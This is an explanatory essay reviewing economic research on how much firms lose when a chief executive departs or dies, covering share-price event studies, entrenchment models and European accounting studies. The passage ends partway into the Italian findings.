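# How indispensable are chief executives? What the evidence measures

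## What it means for a chief executive to be indispensable

A chief executive runs a company from day to day and answers to its board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Dismissals are rare. Lyman (2025) reports in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives* that boards of listed North American companies dismiss about 3% of chief executives a year. Most of these leaders may be good at the work and hard to replace. Or directors may overestimate what the company would lose, or suspect that it would lose nothing but keep the leader because a dismissal is awkward for them. Since the 1980s economists have tried to tell these possibilities apart, often by studying companies that lost a leader for a reason outside the board's control, such as a plane crash or a heart attack.

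A chief executive's indispensability is the amount the firm would lose by replacing them with the best successor it could get, including losses from the transition itself. That successor must be someone the board can find and who is willing to take the job for what the firm will pay. The comparison is with a successor, rather than with having nobody in charge, because companies do not leave the post empty for long. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, traced the successors after 145 sudden deaths of American chief executives, and the median firm took 15 days to name a permanent one.

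Perceived indispensability is how much directors, investors or observers believe a company would lose without its chief executive. A board acts on this belief, even if the actual loss would be different.

### The job, the differences between people, and the individual

Saying that a chief executive "matters" can mean that the job matters, because a company does worse when nobody does it properly. It can also mean that some people do the job better than others, or that the firm cannot replace this particular person without serious loss. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

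Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, recall that Plato praised the philosopher king but recommended a system of education and selection that would make any one ruler replaceable by another who would make much the same decisions. In such a city, the ruler's job would matter a great deal, but no ruler would be indispensable. Berry and Fowler make the same point about their own statistical test, which looks for differences between leaders. If rigorous hiring lets only good candidates through, the test will find no differences, even though putting a random person in charge could do great harm. So a finding that chief executives are all much alike would not show that their work is unimportant.

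How much a firm loses when its chief executive leaves depends on who could replace them, as well as on how much chief executives differ in quality. Large differences alone don't make anyone indispensable. Lyman estimates that, in a median-sized firm, a chief executive at the 95th percentile of quality brings in $155 million more cash a year than one at the 5th. This estimate comes from a structural model, a set of equations for how boards learn, pay and dismiss, fitted to data on 3,627 firms. Lyman did not observe firms actually replacing one such leader with the other. Even if the figure is right, a firm with a leader at the 95th percentile loses little if it can hire one at the 93rd, but a great deal if only mediocre candidates are willing to come. A small firm may also lose a lot when a leader of ordinary ability leaves, if it has no obvious candidate inside and attracts few from outside.

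### Why dismissals cannot settle the question

Lyman's data contain 5,005 changes of leader between 1994 and 2019, of which 1,260 were dismissals. Comparing a firm's results before and after such a change doesn't reliably show how much the leader mattered, because boards chose when to make the change partly based on how the firm was doing. Economists call this endogenous turnover, meaning a change of leader caused by the firm's own performance or prospects.

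A firm that normally earns 10 a year might earn only 4 in a bad year for reasons outside anyone's control. If the board dismisses the chief executive and the firm earns 10 again the next year, the new leader appears in a before-and-after comparison to have raised earnings by 6, although the firm would have recovered under the old one. Boards cannot easily avoid this mistake. Lyman's estimates imply that after 15 years of watching the same chief executive, a board still has about 40% of its initial uncertainty about that person's quality, because luck moves profits so much.

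Boards also make other changes when they replace a chief executive. A board that removes its leader after two bad years may well sell a division or cut the dividend too, and it is impossible to tell from the accounts which of these decisions affected the company's results. Jenter and colleagues say this is why the large changes that earlier researchers found around ordinary turnovers are so hard to attribute to the people involved.

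Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, compared endogenous departures, which boards or executives brought about, with departures that had outside causes. They found unusually large changes in firm policy only after the endogenous departures, and these changes were larger where the firm probably had more candidates to choose from. They interpret this as evidence that the new leader's style does have an effect, but one the board anticipated when it made the appointment. If so, a dismissal shows what happens when a board looks for a particular kind of leader, which is different from showing what the old one was worth. Two years earlier, in a summary of their working paper that Small (2011) posted as *Managers Who Lack Style*, the three economists had called the use of endogenous changes "a major weakness" of earlier research.

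Perhaps the worst problem with using dismissals to measure indispensability is that boards do not dismiss chief executives they believe they cannot do without. Even a perfect analysis of every dismissal would therefore cover mainly leaders whom directors already thought dispensable.

Berry and Fowler offer some contrary evidence. In their data on large American companies, about 11% of chief executives leave in a year, and a one-standard-deviation change in the previous year's results moves that probability by at most 1.5 percentage points, usually by less than one. (For coaches in American professional football, the same change in games won moves it by 13 points.) They simulated the bias that the link between company results and departures would cause in their own test, and found it negligible. That is reassuring for methods that use every change of leader, but much less so for comparisons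 based on dismissals. Their figure combines dismissals with retirements and all other departures, and it measures the response to the previous year's results, while a board may act on what it expects next year.

### What a death should do if the market for leaders works

To interpret a chief executive's death, one needs an idea of what effect it would have in a well-functioning market. Jenter and colleagues start from a competitive assignment model, in which firms compete for executives and nothing prevents a match.

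1. Each firm hires the chief executive who maximizes its value after pay, and each executive joins the firm that offers the most.
2. Each match therefore has a surplus that is zero or more. This match surplus is the difference between the firm's value under its actual chief executive and its value under the next best one it could hire.
3. The executive and the shareholders divide the surplus between them. The model leaves the division open.
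4. When the executive dies, the firm hires the next best candidate. The shareholders lose their part of the surplus and nothing else.

A chief executive's death can therefore never raise the firm's value, because the firm would already have hired any better candidate available at an acceptable price.

When an executive dies, shareholders lose only the part of the match surplus that the executive did not take in pay. Suppose the surplus is 30. If the executive takes 20, the shareholders lose 10. If the executive takes all 30, they lose nothing, even though no one else could have run the firm as well. The share price may therefore not move even when the firm loses a leader of rare ability. This is probably a minor complication for most listed companies. In the 48 sudden deaths for which Jenter and colleagues could compare the pay of the executive and the successor, annual pay changed on average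 by 0.05% of the firm's market value.

The surplus can also be zero because talent is plentiful. If talent varies so gradually among executives that the next best is practically identical to the incumbent, competition removes the surplus. Some of the best-known models of executive pay make this assumption, and economists use them to infer differences in talent from differences in pay. Jenter and colleagues prefer a model with real gaps between candidates because they observe large effects when chief executives die.

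Real markets have frictions. Finding a successor takes time and money, and the handover may disrupt the business. Write S for the match surplus, k for the part of it that the executive keeps, and c for the costs of search and transition. The shareholders' loss from a death is then

loss = S − k + c.

With no frictions, c is zero and k lies between zero and S, so the loss is never negative. Search and transition costs increase the loss. Jenter and colleagues expect it to be largest where the leader has most influence or is hardest to replace: in small firms, firms that are growing fast or in distress, and firms that have recently gone public. They expect deaths to reduce value, but not by too much, where the board does its work well, because a prepared board has a decent successor in view.

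A death raises shareholder value only if the loss in this formula is negative, which can happen in two ways. S may be negative, meaning that the firm had the wrong person and a better one was available. Or k may exceed S, meaning that the firm had the right person but paid more than that person added. In both cases someone failed to act, and the usual explanation is entrenchment, a leader's ability to keep the post when shareholders would gain from a replacement. Some share prices do rise when a chief executive dies suddenly, which the frictionless model cannot explain. The gain from a replacement is visible only if it exceeds c. If a better candidate would add 3 and the handover costs 5, the death appears as a loss of 2, even though the firm had the wrong person.

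Entrenchment also creates a cost that is easily confused with indispensability. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) built a model of boards that learn about their leader's ability and decide whether to dismiss. To match how rarely boards fire CEOs, he had to assume that the average board behaves as if a replacement cost shareholders at least $200 million. He estimates that most of this figure is the dollar equivalent of directors' reluctance to fire someone they may know personally, rather than money shareholders would lose. The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) gives his split as $1 billion of entrenchment per firing and $300 million of direct costs such as severance. Only the direct costs belong in c, because the rest explains why a leader stays and doesn't measure what the firm would lose. Taylor also cautions that shareholders may sensibly accept some entrenchment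 in advance, for instance by appointing a friendly board, to attract a talented leader.

### Two firms

Take two invented firms, each worth 1,000 to its shareholders on the day its chief executive dies.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value under the leader who died | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Value under the successor | 985 | 1,030 |
| Cost of the transition | 5 | 5 |
| Value after the death | 980 | 1,025 |
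| Change | −2% | +2.5% |

Both firms changed in value by at least 2%, but the average effect of the two deaths is only +0.25% because the changes were in opposite directions. Reporting only that average could make it seem that chief executives hardly matter. The average absolute effect, which ignores whether a change is up or down, is 2.25%. If five firms in every nine were like Firm A and the other four like Firm B, the average effect would be exactly zero, but the average absolute effect would still be about 2.2%.

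Jenter and colleagues point out that if successors come from the same range of abilities as the leaders they replace, gains and losses will roughly cancel, however important the individuals are. The average effect therefore shows whether incumbents tend to be better for their firms than their successors, after allowing for the cost of the change. To learn whether individuals make a difference, one has to look at dispersion, meaning how widely the effects vary across firms. A firm's value moves from day to day for many reasons, so the average absolute change would be above zero even if chief executives did nothing. Jenter and colleagues therefore subtract the movement they see on ordinary days.

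A large effect does not necessarily mean that a chief executive is indispensable either. Firm B shows a larger change than Firm A, but its leader was costing shareholders money. Wide dispersion supports the claim that individuals differ, but a board that cites it as a reason to keep its own chief executive assumes that its firm is like Firm A. Even at Firm A, the handover accounted for 5 of the 20 lost. That sum counts towards indispensability because the firm would have to pay it, but the firm would pay it whoever had been in the post, and the board may be able to reduce it by preparing for the succession.

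The main kinds of study compare different things. Studies of share prices after a sudden death compare the dead leader with the successor investors expect, net of transition costs and any change in pay. Studies of profits after a death compare the dead leader with the actual successor. Studies of chief executives who spend time in hospital but keep the post compare the same person at work and absent or distracted, so they bear on whether the job matters. Research on executives who change firms examines whether a person's results or policies carry over from one company to the next, and statistical breakdowns of profit differences compare the leaders who have held these posts with one another and with chance. Both bear on whether individuals differ. Only the studies of deaths compare a leader with a replacement, and that replacement is the one the board picked, who may not be the best it could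 have had.

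## How share prices react when a chief executive dies suddenly

The share price of a listed company depends on what investors expect the company to earn for its owners, which depends partly on who they think will run it. If the chief executive dies without warning, investors revise their expectations within hours. The change in price shows how much they think the company has lost or gained by having the next leader instead of the one who died. When Melvin Gordon, the chairman and chief executive of the sweet maker Tootsie Roll, died unexpectedly in January 2015, the company's value rose at once by 7%, or about $140 million, according to *Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs' importance* (Gilroy, 2016).

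### How an event study works

An event study compares how a share price moves when news arrives with how it would be expected to move without the news. The comparison is needed because Tootsie Roll's shares would probably have moved a little that day even if Gordon had lived.

1. Find the first day on which investors could have heard the news, and call it day 0.
2. Estimate the return that the share would have earned without the news. This is the expected return.
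3. Subtract the expected return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return, the part that market movements do not explain.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over a few days, known as the window, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to digest it. The sum is the cumulative abnormal return.

For share i on day t, with R for the return,

abnormal return(i, t) = R(i, t) − expected R(i, t).

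Estimating the expected return takes the most judgement. Jenter and colleagues use the whole market's return on the same day. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017), in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs*, fit a model to each share's trading in the year before the death, leaving out the last 30 trading days. Such a model might show that a share usually moves by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%. If the market rises by 1% on the day of the death and the share falls by 3%, the abnormal return is −4% by the first method and −4.2% by the second.

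Nobody can observe what the share price would have done without the news, so any error in the expected return carries over into the abnormal return. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that this can badly mislead researchers when markets are turbulent, when the window runs to months or years, or when the timing of the events depends on market conditions. The paper re-examines a well-known study of firms with political connections during the 2008 financial crisis. The apparent benefit of the connections disappears when those firms are compared with a portfolio of other shares that had tracked them closely in the past. But the paper finds that the choice of model makes hardly any difference for short windows and events scattered at random over time.

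Sudden deaths are close to this favourable case, since they happen at unpredictable times and the windows last only a few days. Jenter and colleagues got similar results with a second way of estimating the expected return. This is reassuring mainly about averages, because errors for individual firms tend to cancel over many deaths. The same errors make the reactions look more dispersed than they are. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu regard a single firm's abnormal return as no more than a case study, so the 7% at Tootsie Roll is weak evidence about Gordon.

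Researchers prefer to study sudden deaths because they take investors by surprise. Investors often expect a retirement, so the share price already reflects it by the time it happens. Jenter and colleagues count a death as sudden only if they found no earlier report of poor health. Heart attacks caused half of the 152 sudden deaths in their sample, and accidents caused a quarter.

A death could still be related to the firm's troubles, for example through stress. Jenter and colleagues left out ten suicides for this reason. They also checked share returns over periods of one month to two years before the sudden deaths and found no sign that the firms had been doing badly. Quigley and colleagues found no unusual price movement in the five days before the deaths in their sample, which suggests that the deaths surprised investors.

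### Early studies found small averages

*An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (Johnson, Magee and colleagues, 1985) was the first study of this kind. It covered 53 deaths of senior executives, 33 of them chief executives. On average, the deaths had little systematic effect on share prices between the day of the death and the publication of the obituary. But returns varied more than usual between firms when the news came out, so investors were evidently reacting to the deaths, in different directions.

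Johnson and colleagues also found that the reaction was related to measures of the executive's ability, responsibility for decisions, and the cost of renegotiating or ending the employment contract, and to whether the executive had founded the company. Prices tended to rise when a founder died and to fall when another executive did, which is surprising if one expects founders to be the hardest executives to replace.

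Later studies mostly confirmed the small average. Jenter and colleagues list six studies, including the one by Johnson and colleagues, whose average abnormal returns on the day of the announcement lie between −0.74% and +0.76%. One exception was *To Be or Not To Be* (Etebari, Horrigan and Landwehr, 1987), which found a negative reaction on the day, but over the next thirty days share prices rose after the deaths of chairmen and changed little after the deaths of presidents. (Many American firms of the time did not use the title of chief executive, so either could be the top job.) Unrelated news has more time to affect the price over thirty days, which makes the later rise harder to attribute to the deaths.

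Most of these studies had well under a hundred chief executives. To get larger samples, many researchers added chairmen, presidents and other senior people, which probably dilutes the measured effect of losing the person in charge. A sample of fifty can be enough to estimate an average, but dividing it into founders and others, or old and young, leaves very small groups.

Quigley and colleagues recount that Hayes and Schaefer (1999) compared chief executives who left to run another firm with those who died, reasoning that an executive another company wants to hire is probably better than average. Share prices reacted more negatively to these departures than to deaths, as one would expect if investors can tell able leaders from ordinary ones. But an executive may also leave because they know the firm's prospects are poor, and investors could have been reacting to that.

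### Large movements in both directions

The largest study that covers only chief executives and also follows their firms' later results is by Jenter and colleagues, revised in May 2026 and now titled *Heterogeneous CEO Death Effects*. They searched news reports, press releases and company filings and found 449 chief executives of listed American firms who died in office between 1980 and 2012. They had share returns for 145 of the 152 who died suddenly.

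On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was −1.72%. This is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an average so far from zero. Share prices fell at about two thirds of the 145 firms. On average, they recovered a little over the next two days. The average cumulative abnormal return from the day before the announcement to the second day after it was −1.02%, which is not statistically significant.

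The individual firms had a very different experience, as one can see by comparing these four days with four ordinary days shortly before.

| | Around the announcement | Ordinary days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-hit tenth of firms | −13% or worse | −6.1% or worse |
| Best-performing tenth of firms | +11% or better | +6.4% or better |
| Average movement, up or down | 7.6% | 4.0% |

Jenter and colleagues report the difference in the last row, about 3.6 percentage points, as the additional movement caused by a death. They think this estimate is probably too low, because firms postpone other announcements when their leader dies, so there is less ordinary news than usual.

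Another reason to think that 3.6 points understates the typical effect is that ordinary news and news of the death sometimes push the price in opposite directions and partly cancel. If the two effects are independent and both follow a bell curve, the squares of their average sizes add up, so the average effect of the death alone would be the square root of 7.6² − 4.0², or about 6.5%. These assumptions are only approximately true, and a few very large movements may strongly affect the averages. But a typical effect of several per cent of a company's value seems plausible, even though rises and falls average out to nearly zero.

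These figures are good evidence that investors don't regard chief executives as interchangeable. They are much weaker evidence that chief executives are indispensable, since the share price rose over the four days in 43% of cases. Some of those rises were ordinary movement unrelated to the death, but rises of 11% or more were far more common than on ordinary days, which would not happen if companies could easily replace their leaders.

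### Whose death lowers the price

Jenter and colleagues next looked for characteristics that separate the losses from the gains. The table gives average cumulative abnormal returns over the same four days.

| Group | Deaths | Average reaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 59 years old | 78 | −3.4% |
| 59 to 65 | 43 | +0.3% |
| Over 65 | 24 | +4.4% |
| Founders under 59 | 22 | −5.9% |
| Founders over 65 | 11 | +7.0% |
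| Less than 8 years in office | 62 | −3.8% |
| More than 18 years in office | 30 | +2.1% |
| Smallest third of firms | 46 | −6.7% |
| Largest third of firms | 45 | +1.6% |

The gains for long-serving leaders and for the largest firms are not statistically significant, but the differences between the top and bottom groups are. Firms that had gone public within the past six years lost 4.0% on average, while firms that had been public for longer gained 0.7%, which is not statistically significant.

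The average share-price reaction to a founder's death was −1.03%, almost the same as the −1.01% for other chief executives. But the founders' average combines large losses when young founders died with large gains when old ones did, so it is again a poor guide to either group. Graham, Kim and Leary (2020) studied 149 sudden deaths and found more favourable reactions to the deaths of powerful leaders, meaning founders, chairmen and those with long tenure. Jenter and colleagues describe that result as broadly consistent with theirs, but both samples cover American deaths from overlapping years and probably include many of the same people.

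Older chief executives have often been in office for a long time, so to separate the effects of age and tenure, Jenter and colleagues divided their sample at the median age of 62 and the median tenure of 14 years. After adjusting for firm characteristics, they found that the death of a younger chief executive lowered the share price by 3% to 4%, whether tenure was short or long. The death of an older one raised it by 3.7% if tenure was long and made little difference if tenure was short.

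They attribute this pattern to entrenchment. If many leaders become less valuable to their firm as they age, an ordinary board will remove those no longer worth keeping, so the older leaders who remain are mostly good ones. But a founder, or someone who has run the company for twenty years, may be too powerful to remove, and shareholders then gain when such a leader dies. Entrenchment also explains why share prices fell by about 3% when older leaders died who had short tenures and had not founded their firm, since they had little power to resist dismissal.

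The explanation fits well, but it was proposed after the pattern was found, and the groups are small. Only four founders were both old and short-tenured. Most chief executives have also retired by their late sixties, so the 24 who died in office after 65 were people who had stayed on, and their deaths may show little about older executives in general.

Part of the age difference could come from how much longer investors expected each leader to stay, since a death only brings forward a departure that would have happened eventually. If a leader adds 1% of the firm's value each year, losing them ten years early costs shareholders much more than losing them one year early. Deaths could therefore cost shareholders more when leaders are young, even if young leaders are no better than old ones. This cannot explain why prices rise when old leaders die. Those gains are more striking because shareholders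 would probably not have waited long for a successor anyway.

The deaths of chief executives who had been ill for some time add a little more evidence of entrenchment. Jenter and colleagues could identify when the illness became public in 80 cases. Share prices fell by an insignificant 1% at the news of the illness, but rose by a significant 2% when the leader died or resigned. Jenter and colleagues infer that many sick leaders stay longer than shareholders would like, though investors may also have been glad to know who would be in charge. The total change over the whole illness, which lasted 196 days on average, was small and too imprecise to mean much, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu warn about windows of that length.

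The large losses at small firms match what Jenter and colleagues expected. They also affect how far the findings apply elsewhere, because the median firm in the sudden-death sample had assets of only $82 million. For directors of a large company, the most relevant figure in the table may be the average reaction for the largest third of firms, which was, if anything, slightly positive.

Even so, these averages are a poor guide to any individual chief executive. In Jenter and colleagues' best-fitting statistical model, age, tenure, founder and chairman status, firm size, profitability, market valuation and recent listing together explained less than 35% of the variation in share price reactions. The rest is variation among leaders who are similar on these measures. Investors seem to have considered some old, long-serving chief executives valuable and others harmful, and the same was true of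 most other groups.

### Pay, handovers and takeovers

The share price reaction reflects the abilities of the late chief executive and the successor, the change in pay, and the cost of the handover. If the late chief executive had resisted selling the company, investors may also now expect someone to buy it.

The yearly changes in pay were tiny relative to the value of the firms but can add up, so Jenter and colleagues assumed that each change would last for ten years, converted it to a value on the day of the death and removed it from the share price reaction. The tenth of these firms with the largest gains had gained at least 6.3% before the correction and at least 10.1% after it. The gains should have shrunk if shareholders had gained mainly because they no longer had to pay an expensive leader. Successors often earned more than the person they replaced, so investors must have expected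 something else from them, presumably better management. The correction weakened some of the differences by age and tenure, but pay data were available for only 48 deaths, too few to determine how much of those differences is due to pay.

The cost of the handover is harder to isolate. Jenter and colleagues recorded how quickly each firm named a permanent successor and whether that person came from outside. About a third of the firms named one within a week, always an insider, and 78% had named one within six months. Neither the speed of the appointment nor the choice between an insider and an outsider was significantly related to the share price reaction, and adding them to the analysis left the effects of age, tenure and founder status almost unchanged.

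This is only indirect evidence of the harm from disruption. A firm badly hurt by the death may hurry to name a successor, which would make fast appointments look harmful. We also can't tell from the share price how much of the damage comes from weeks of confusion and how much from years under a weaker leader. But disruption can explain only falls in the share price, since it gives shareholders no reason to pay more when a leader dies.

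Expected takeovers do not appear to explain the rises. Founders sometimes refuse to sell, and a buyer usually pays more than the market price, so a founder's death could raise the share price by making a sale more likely. But Jenter and colleagues followed the firms for three years and found that those whose shares had risen most were bought about as often as similar companies that had not lost a leader.

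### Were investors right?

The evidence so far concerns investors' expectations, and investors, like directors, may misjudge leaders. Rakesh Khurana argued in a 2002 book that investors overestimate how much chief executives matter. If he is right, large price movements after a death might show only that many investors share a false belief.

Jenter and colleagues tested this by following the firms' results from the last financial year before the death to two years after it. They compared each firm with up to five others of similar size, from the same industry where possible. On average, return on assets (operating profit as a percentage of what the firm owns) fell by 0.1 percentage points relative to the comparison firms, and profit margins by 0.5 points. Neither change is distinguishable from zero, which agrees with what Fee and colleagues found in a smaller sample.

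But the changes varied more between firms than they did in the comparison group, by 1.3 percentage points for return on assets and 3.9 for profit margins. Before the death, the median firm in the full sample had a return on assets of 6.0% and a margin of 7.5%. Results varied especially widely after founders died. Like share prices, profits rose a lot at some firms and fell a lot at others, and the average change was close to zero.

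To test whether the firms whose shares fell were also the ones whose profits later fell, Jenter and colleagues sorted the firms into thirds by share price reaction. The table compares the outcomes of the worst and best thirds, in percentage points relative to the comparison firms. Failure means bankruptcy, liquidation or removal from the stock exchange in distress.

| | Worst reactions | Best reactions | Gap |
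| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in return on assets | −3.2 | +2.0 | 5.2 |
| Change in profit margin | −10.1 | +4.4 | 14.5 |
| Failure within three years | +8.5 | −5.7 | 14.2 |

The gaps in profits are statistically significant. Within a few days, investors could generally tell which firms would do worse without their old leader and which would do better. Their reactions predicted the change in profits much better than the leader's age or tenure, neither of which was a reliable predictor.

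The 14.2-point gap in failure rates rests on very few firms, because only 12 of the 138 in this comparison failed within three years. Each third contains about 46 firms, so a single failure moves its rate by about 2 points, and the gap amounts to six or seven companies. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The gap is in the same direction as the profit figures, but it would not be convincing without them.

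Both results call for caution, partly because share prices respond to all sorts of news. These shares moved by 4% on average in four ordinary days, and a firm that loses a big customer in the week its leader dies will have both a bad share price reaction and bad profits later. The comparison firms were the same size and often in the same industry, but they may not have had equally bad news. Some of the link between share price reactions and later profits would therefore probably exist even if the leader had made no difference. A steep fall in the share price might also harm the firm, for instance by making lenders nervous.

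The results for small firms are also hard to interpret. Their share prices fell by far the most, yet Jenter and colleagues found no corresponding fall in the firms' profits two years later. The damage may take longer to appear, or it may take the form of missed growth. Investors may also have been too pessimistic about small firms losing their leader. If so, they overestimated how indispensable chief executives were in the group of firms where one would most expect them to be indispensable.

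The results have also changed between versions. In a preliminary draft of January 2016, with 162 sudden deaths, Jenter and colleagues reported a significant average fall of 2.32% over three days. The daily averages in the 2026 version add up to a fall of about 1.7% from the day before the announcement to the day after. In the draft, share prices fell 8.8% over three days when young founders died, compared with 5.9% over four days in the later version. More importantly, the researchers found no evidence in 2016 that the deaths affected profits, and concluded that investors might be wrong or that they themselves had not looked at the right aspect of performance. They found an effect on profits only after looking at dispersion and sorting firms by share price reaction. Those methods are sensible when gains and losses cancel, but the researchers turned to them after simpler tests had failed,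 which is a reason to see whether the result holds for another set of deaths.

Investors can also rank firms correctly more easily than they can judge the size of each leader's effect. If they exaggerated every effect by half, the same companies would still make up the worst third and the best third. The profit figures give no clear sign of such exaggeration. A drop of 3.2 points in return on assets is more than half of what the median firm in the sudden-death sample had been earning, proportionally much more than most of the share price falls. But that estimate is too imprecise to rely on, and profits may recover. The evidence that investors can distinguish between leaders is therefore stronger than the evidence that a 13% fall in the share price values a leader fairly.

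### Larger reactions since the 1950s

Quigley and colleagues asked whether investors have come to attach more importance to chief executives. They started from 2,099 deaths of American executives between 1950 and 2009 and excluded people who were not chief executives, people at private firms, and people whose deaths investors could have expected. For example, they left out anyone who survived for a day after a heart attack. That left 240 sudden deaths. They measured the share price reaction from the day of the death to the third trading day after it.

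| Period | Average reaction | Average size, up or down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1950–1969 | −0.02% | 3.0% |
| 1970–1989 | −0.60% | 5.2% |
| 1990–2009 | −0.33% | 7.9% |

The average price reaction stayed close to zero throughout, while the typical size of the reaction, whether a rise or a fall, more than doubled. The price rose in 42% of cases, almost the same proportion as in the later study by Jenter and colleagues. The average rise was 5.9%, larger than the average fall of 4.7%. After allowing for industry, firm revenue and several characteristics of the leader, Quigley and colleagues estimated that the size of the reaction grew by 0.08 percentage points a year. That comes to nearly 5 percentage points over sixty years, or about $65 million for the average firm in their sample.

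One objection is that share prices may have become more volatile in general. Quigley and colleagues reply that, according to earlier research, markets had not become substantially more volatile. This only partly answers the objection, because abnormal returns already exclude most of the movement of the market as a whole. The objection depends on how much a company's shares move for reasons specific to that company, which can increase even if the market is no more volatile.

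Unlike Jenter and colleagues, Quigley and colleagues did not subtract the movement on ordinary days. In the most recent period they measured an average movement of 7.9%, close to the 7.6% that Jenter and colleagues found over a window of the same length. A little over half of that 7.6% was movement that the shares would have shown in an ordinary week. If ordinary movements were smaller in the 1950s, part of the growth in reactions has nothing to do with chief executives. Longer windows make the problem worse because more unrelated news can reach investors. Lehigh University's *Sudden CEO Deaths Rock the Stock Market, Now More Than Ever*, a news release on an earlier version of Quigley and colleagues' study, reports a rise from 7.0% to 14.7% for a window running from the day before the death to thirty days after it.

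Quigley and colleagues also measured reactions to the deaths of board chairs who were not chief executives and presumably had less influence on the business, which allows a rough correction for the general trend. The average size of these reactions rose from 2.4% in the first period to 4.3% in the last, an increase of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for chief executives. Subtracting the chairs' increase as an estimate of the general trend leaves about 3 points for chief executives. Between the second and third periods, reactions to chief executives' deaths grew, while reactions to chairs' deaths did not. This makes it more likely that investors' opinion of the chief executive's job really changed, though firms with a separate chair may differ from other firms.

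Investors may now attach more importance to chief executives without finding them harder to replace. In every period, large share-price gains after a sudden death grew along with large losses. Investors could be responding to leaders' greater freedom to change their companies, for better or worse. Quigley and colleagues suggest that share options may have encouraged executives to take bigger risks.

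Quigley and colleagues studied deaths up to 2009, and Jenter and colleagues up to 2012, so it is uncertain whether the trend has continued. Boards have had time since then to prepare better for losing a leader, which should make the falls in share prices smaller. If boards have also become more willing to remove leaders who stay too long, the rises should be smaller too.

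## What happens to a firm's profits and survival after a leader is lost

Most companies are private firms with no share price, often small and run by their founders, so researchers have to use accounts to measure what such a firm loses when its leader dies. Denmark, Norway and Italy collect accounts even from small companies and keep official records of deaths, and economists have combined the two to follow thousands of firms. Accounts show a firm's actual results rather than investors' expectations, but they are available only once a year and also reflect everything else that happened that year.

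### Comparing firms that lost a leader with firms that did not

If a firm's profits fall after its founder dies, they might have fallen anyway, for example because of a recession. Researchers therefore look for similar firms whose leaders lived. Suppose a firm earned 8% on its assets in the year before the death and 5% in the year after, while a similar firm went from 8% to 7%. The first firm's return fell by 3 points and the second's by 1, so the estimated effect of the death is a fall of 2 points. In general,

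effect = (after − before, in the firm that lost its leader) − (after − before, in the comparison firm).

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes any permanent difference between the two firms and the effect of events that hit both equally. It fails if the two were already following different trends before the death, so researchers also check the earlier years. The Danish, Norwegian and Italian researchers all did so and found no sign of this problem.

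Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, note that Norwegian founders who die within a few years of starting a firm are older and wealthier on average than those who survive. So for each firm that lost its founder, they looked for a comparison firm that had started in the same year and whose founder had been about equally likely to die, judging by characteristics at the start. They also checked whether founders who knew they were ill might have started smaller firms, and found that the two groups of firms had similar numbers of employees and similar capital in their first year.

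### Danish chief executives and their families

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2010) linked the chief executives of Danish limited companies to the civil register, which records each person's spouse, parents and children. It identified 6,753 deaths between 1994 and 2002, including those of 1,015 chief executives, 733 spouses, 282 children, 3,061 parents and 1,364 parents-in-law.

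After a chief executive died, the firm's operating return on assets fell by an average of 1.7 percentage points compared with its industry. After a chief executive's relative died, it fell by 0.7 points. The average fall across all the deaths was 0.9 points, which the three economists describe as an 11% decline. On that basis, the fall after a chief executive's own death was roughly a fifth of normal profitability. Investment and sales growth also declined.

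After a relative's death, the chief executive remains in charge but is grieving and probably spends less time at work. The fall in profits therefore suggests that the chief executive's attention matters, but it doesn't show how well someone else would have done the job. Studies of hospital stays rely on the same idea. Profits fell most after the death of a child, followed by that of a spouse, while the death of a mother-in-law had no significant effect. The loss of relatives who worked for the firm probably doesn't explain the fall, since profits fell by a similar amount when the relative was under 16 or over 75 and so unlikely to have been an employee.

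Bennedsen and colleagues found no robust evidence that profits fell when a board member or someone in a board member's family died. This makes it less likely that any death among a firm's senior people would have had the same effect. Profits fell 1.5 points more after a death in a chief executive's immediate family than after a similar death in a board member's family.

Why profits fell after the chief executive died is less clear. The successor may have been less able, or the firm may have gone for some time without anyone to make decisions. The difference in profitability disappeared from the third year after the death, which suggests that disruption was important, because the gap should have lasted if successors had been permanently worse. The owners still lost money, since the firms did not later earn unusually high profits to make up for the fall.

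The losses were larger in fast-growing industries and in firms that did research and development. They were also concentrated in firms whose chief executive had been in the post for at least two years, and shocks to older chief executives did no significant harm. Bennedsen and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are hard to interpret, because a fast-growing firm may have a more valuable leader or may just find it harder to replace one. They also could not separate sudden deaths from expected ones. They think this makes their estimates too low, presumably because a firm may already have suffered, or prepared, during a long illness.

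These results come from working papers, and the main figures are the same in the 2007 and 2010 versions. In the 2007 version, Bennedsen and colleagues caution that they tested only whether a chief executive's absence affects a firm's performance, and did not directly test whether chief executives add economic value.

### The supply of successors in Italy

If how indispensable a leader is depends on who is available to take over, losing one should do more harm where good successors are scarce. Sauvagnat and Schivardi (2023), in *Are Executives in Short Supply?*, tested this with Italian social security records. They identified 1,076 executives who died at 60 or younger between 2005 and 2015. These were senior employees with the authority to run a firm or part of it, so many were not chief executives, although the median firm had only one executive.

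Sauvagnat and Schivardi divided Italy into about 600 commuting areas and 19 industries, and treated each combination of area and industry as a separate labour market. Prato, for example, has a large textile industry, so a textile firm there has many experienced executives nearby, while a chemical firm in the same town has few. They called markets with many executives thick and those with few thin, setting the cutoff so that half the firms fell in each group. Defining markets this way is reasonable because about 35% of executives hired from other firms came from the same area and industry, whereas less than 2% would have done so if they had moved at random.

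In the year of the death and the three years after it, return on assets fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In thin markets it fell by 1.8 points, a large drop for firms that typically earned about 4%, and took four to five years to recover. In thick markets the estimated fall was 0.1 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

They explain the difference with a model of how firms search for executives.

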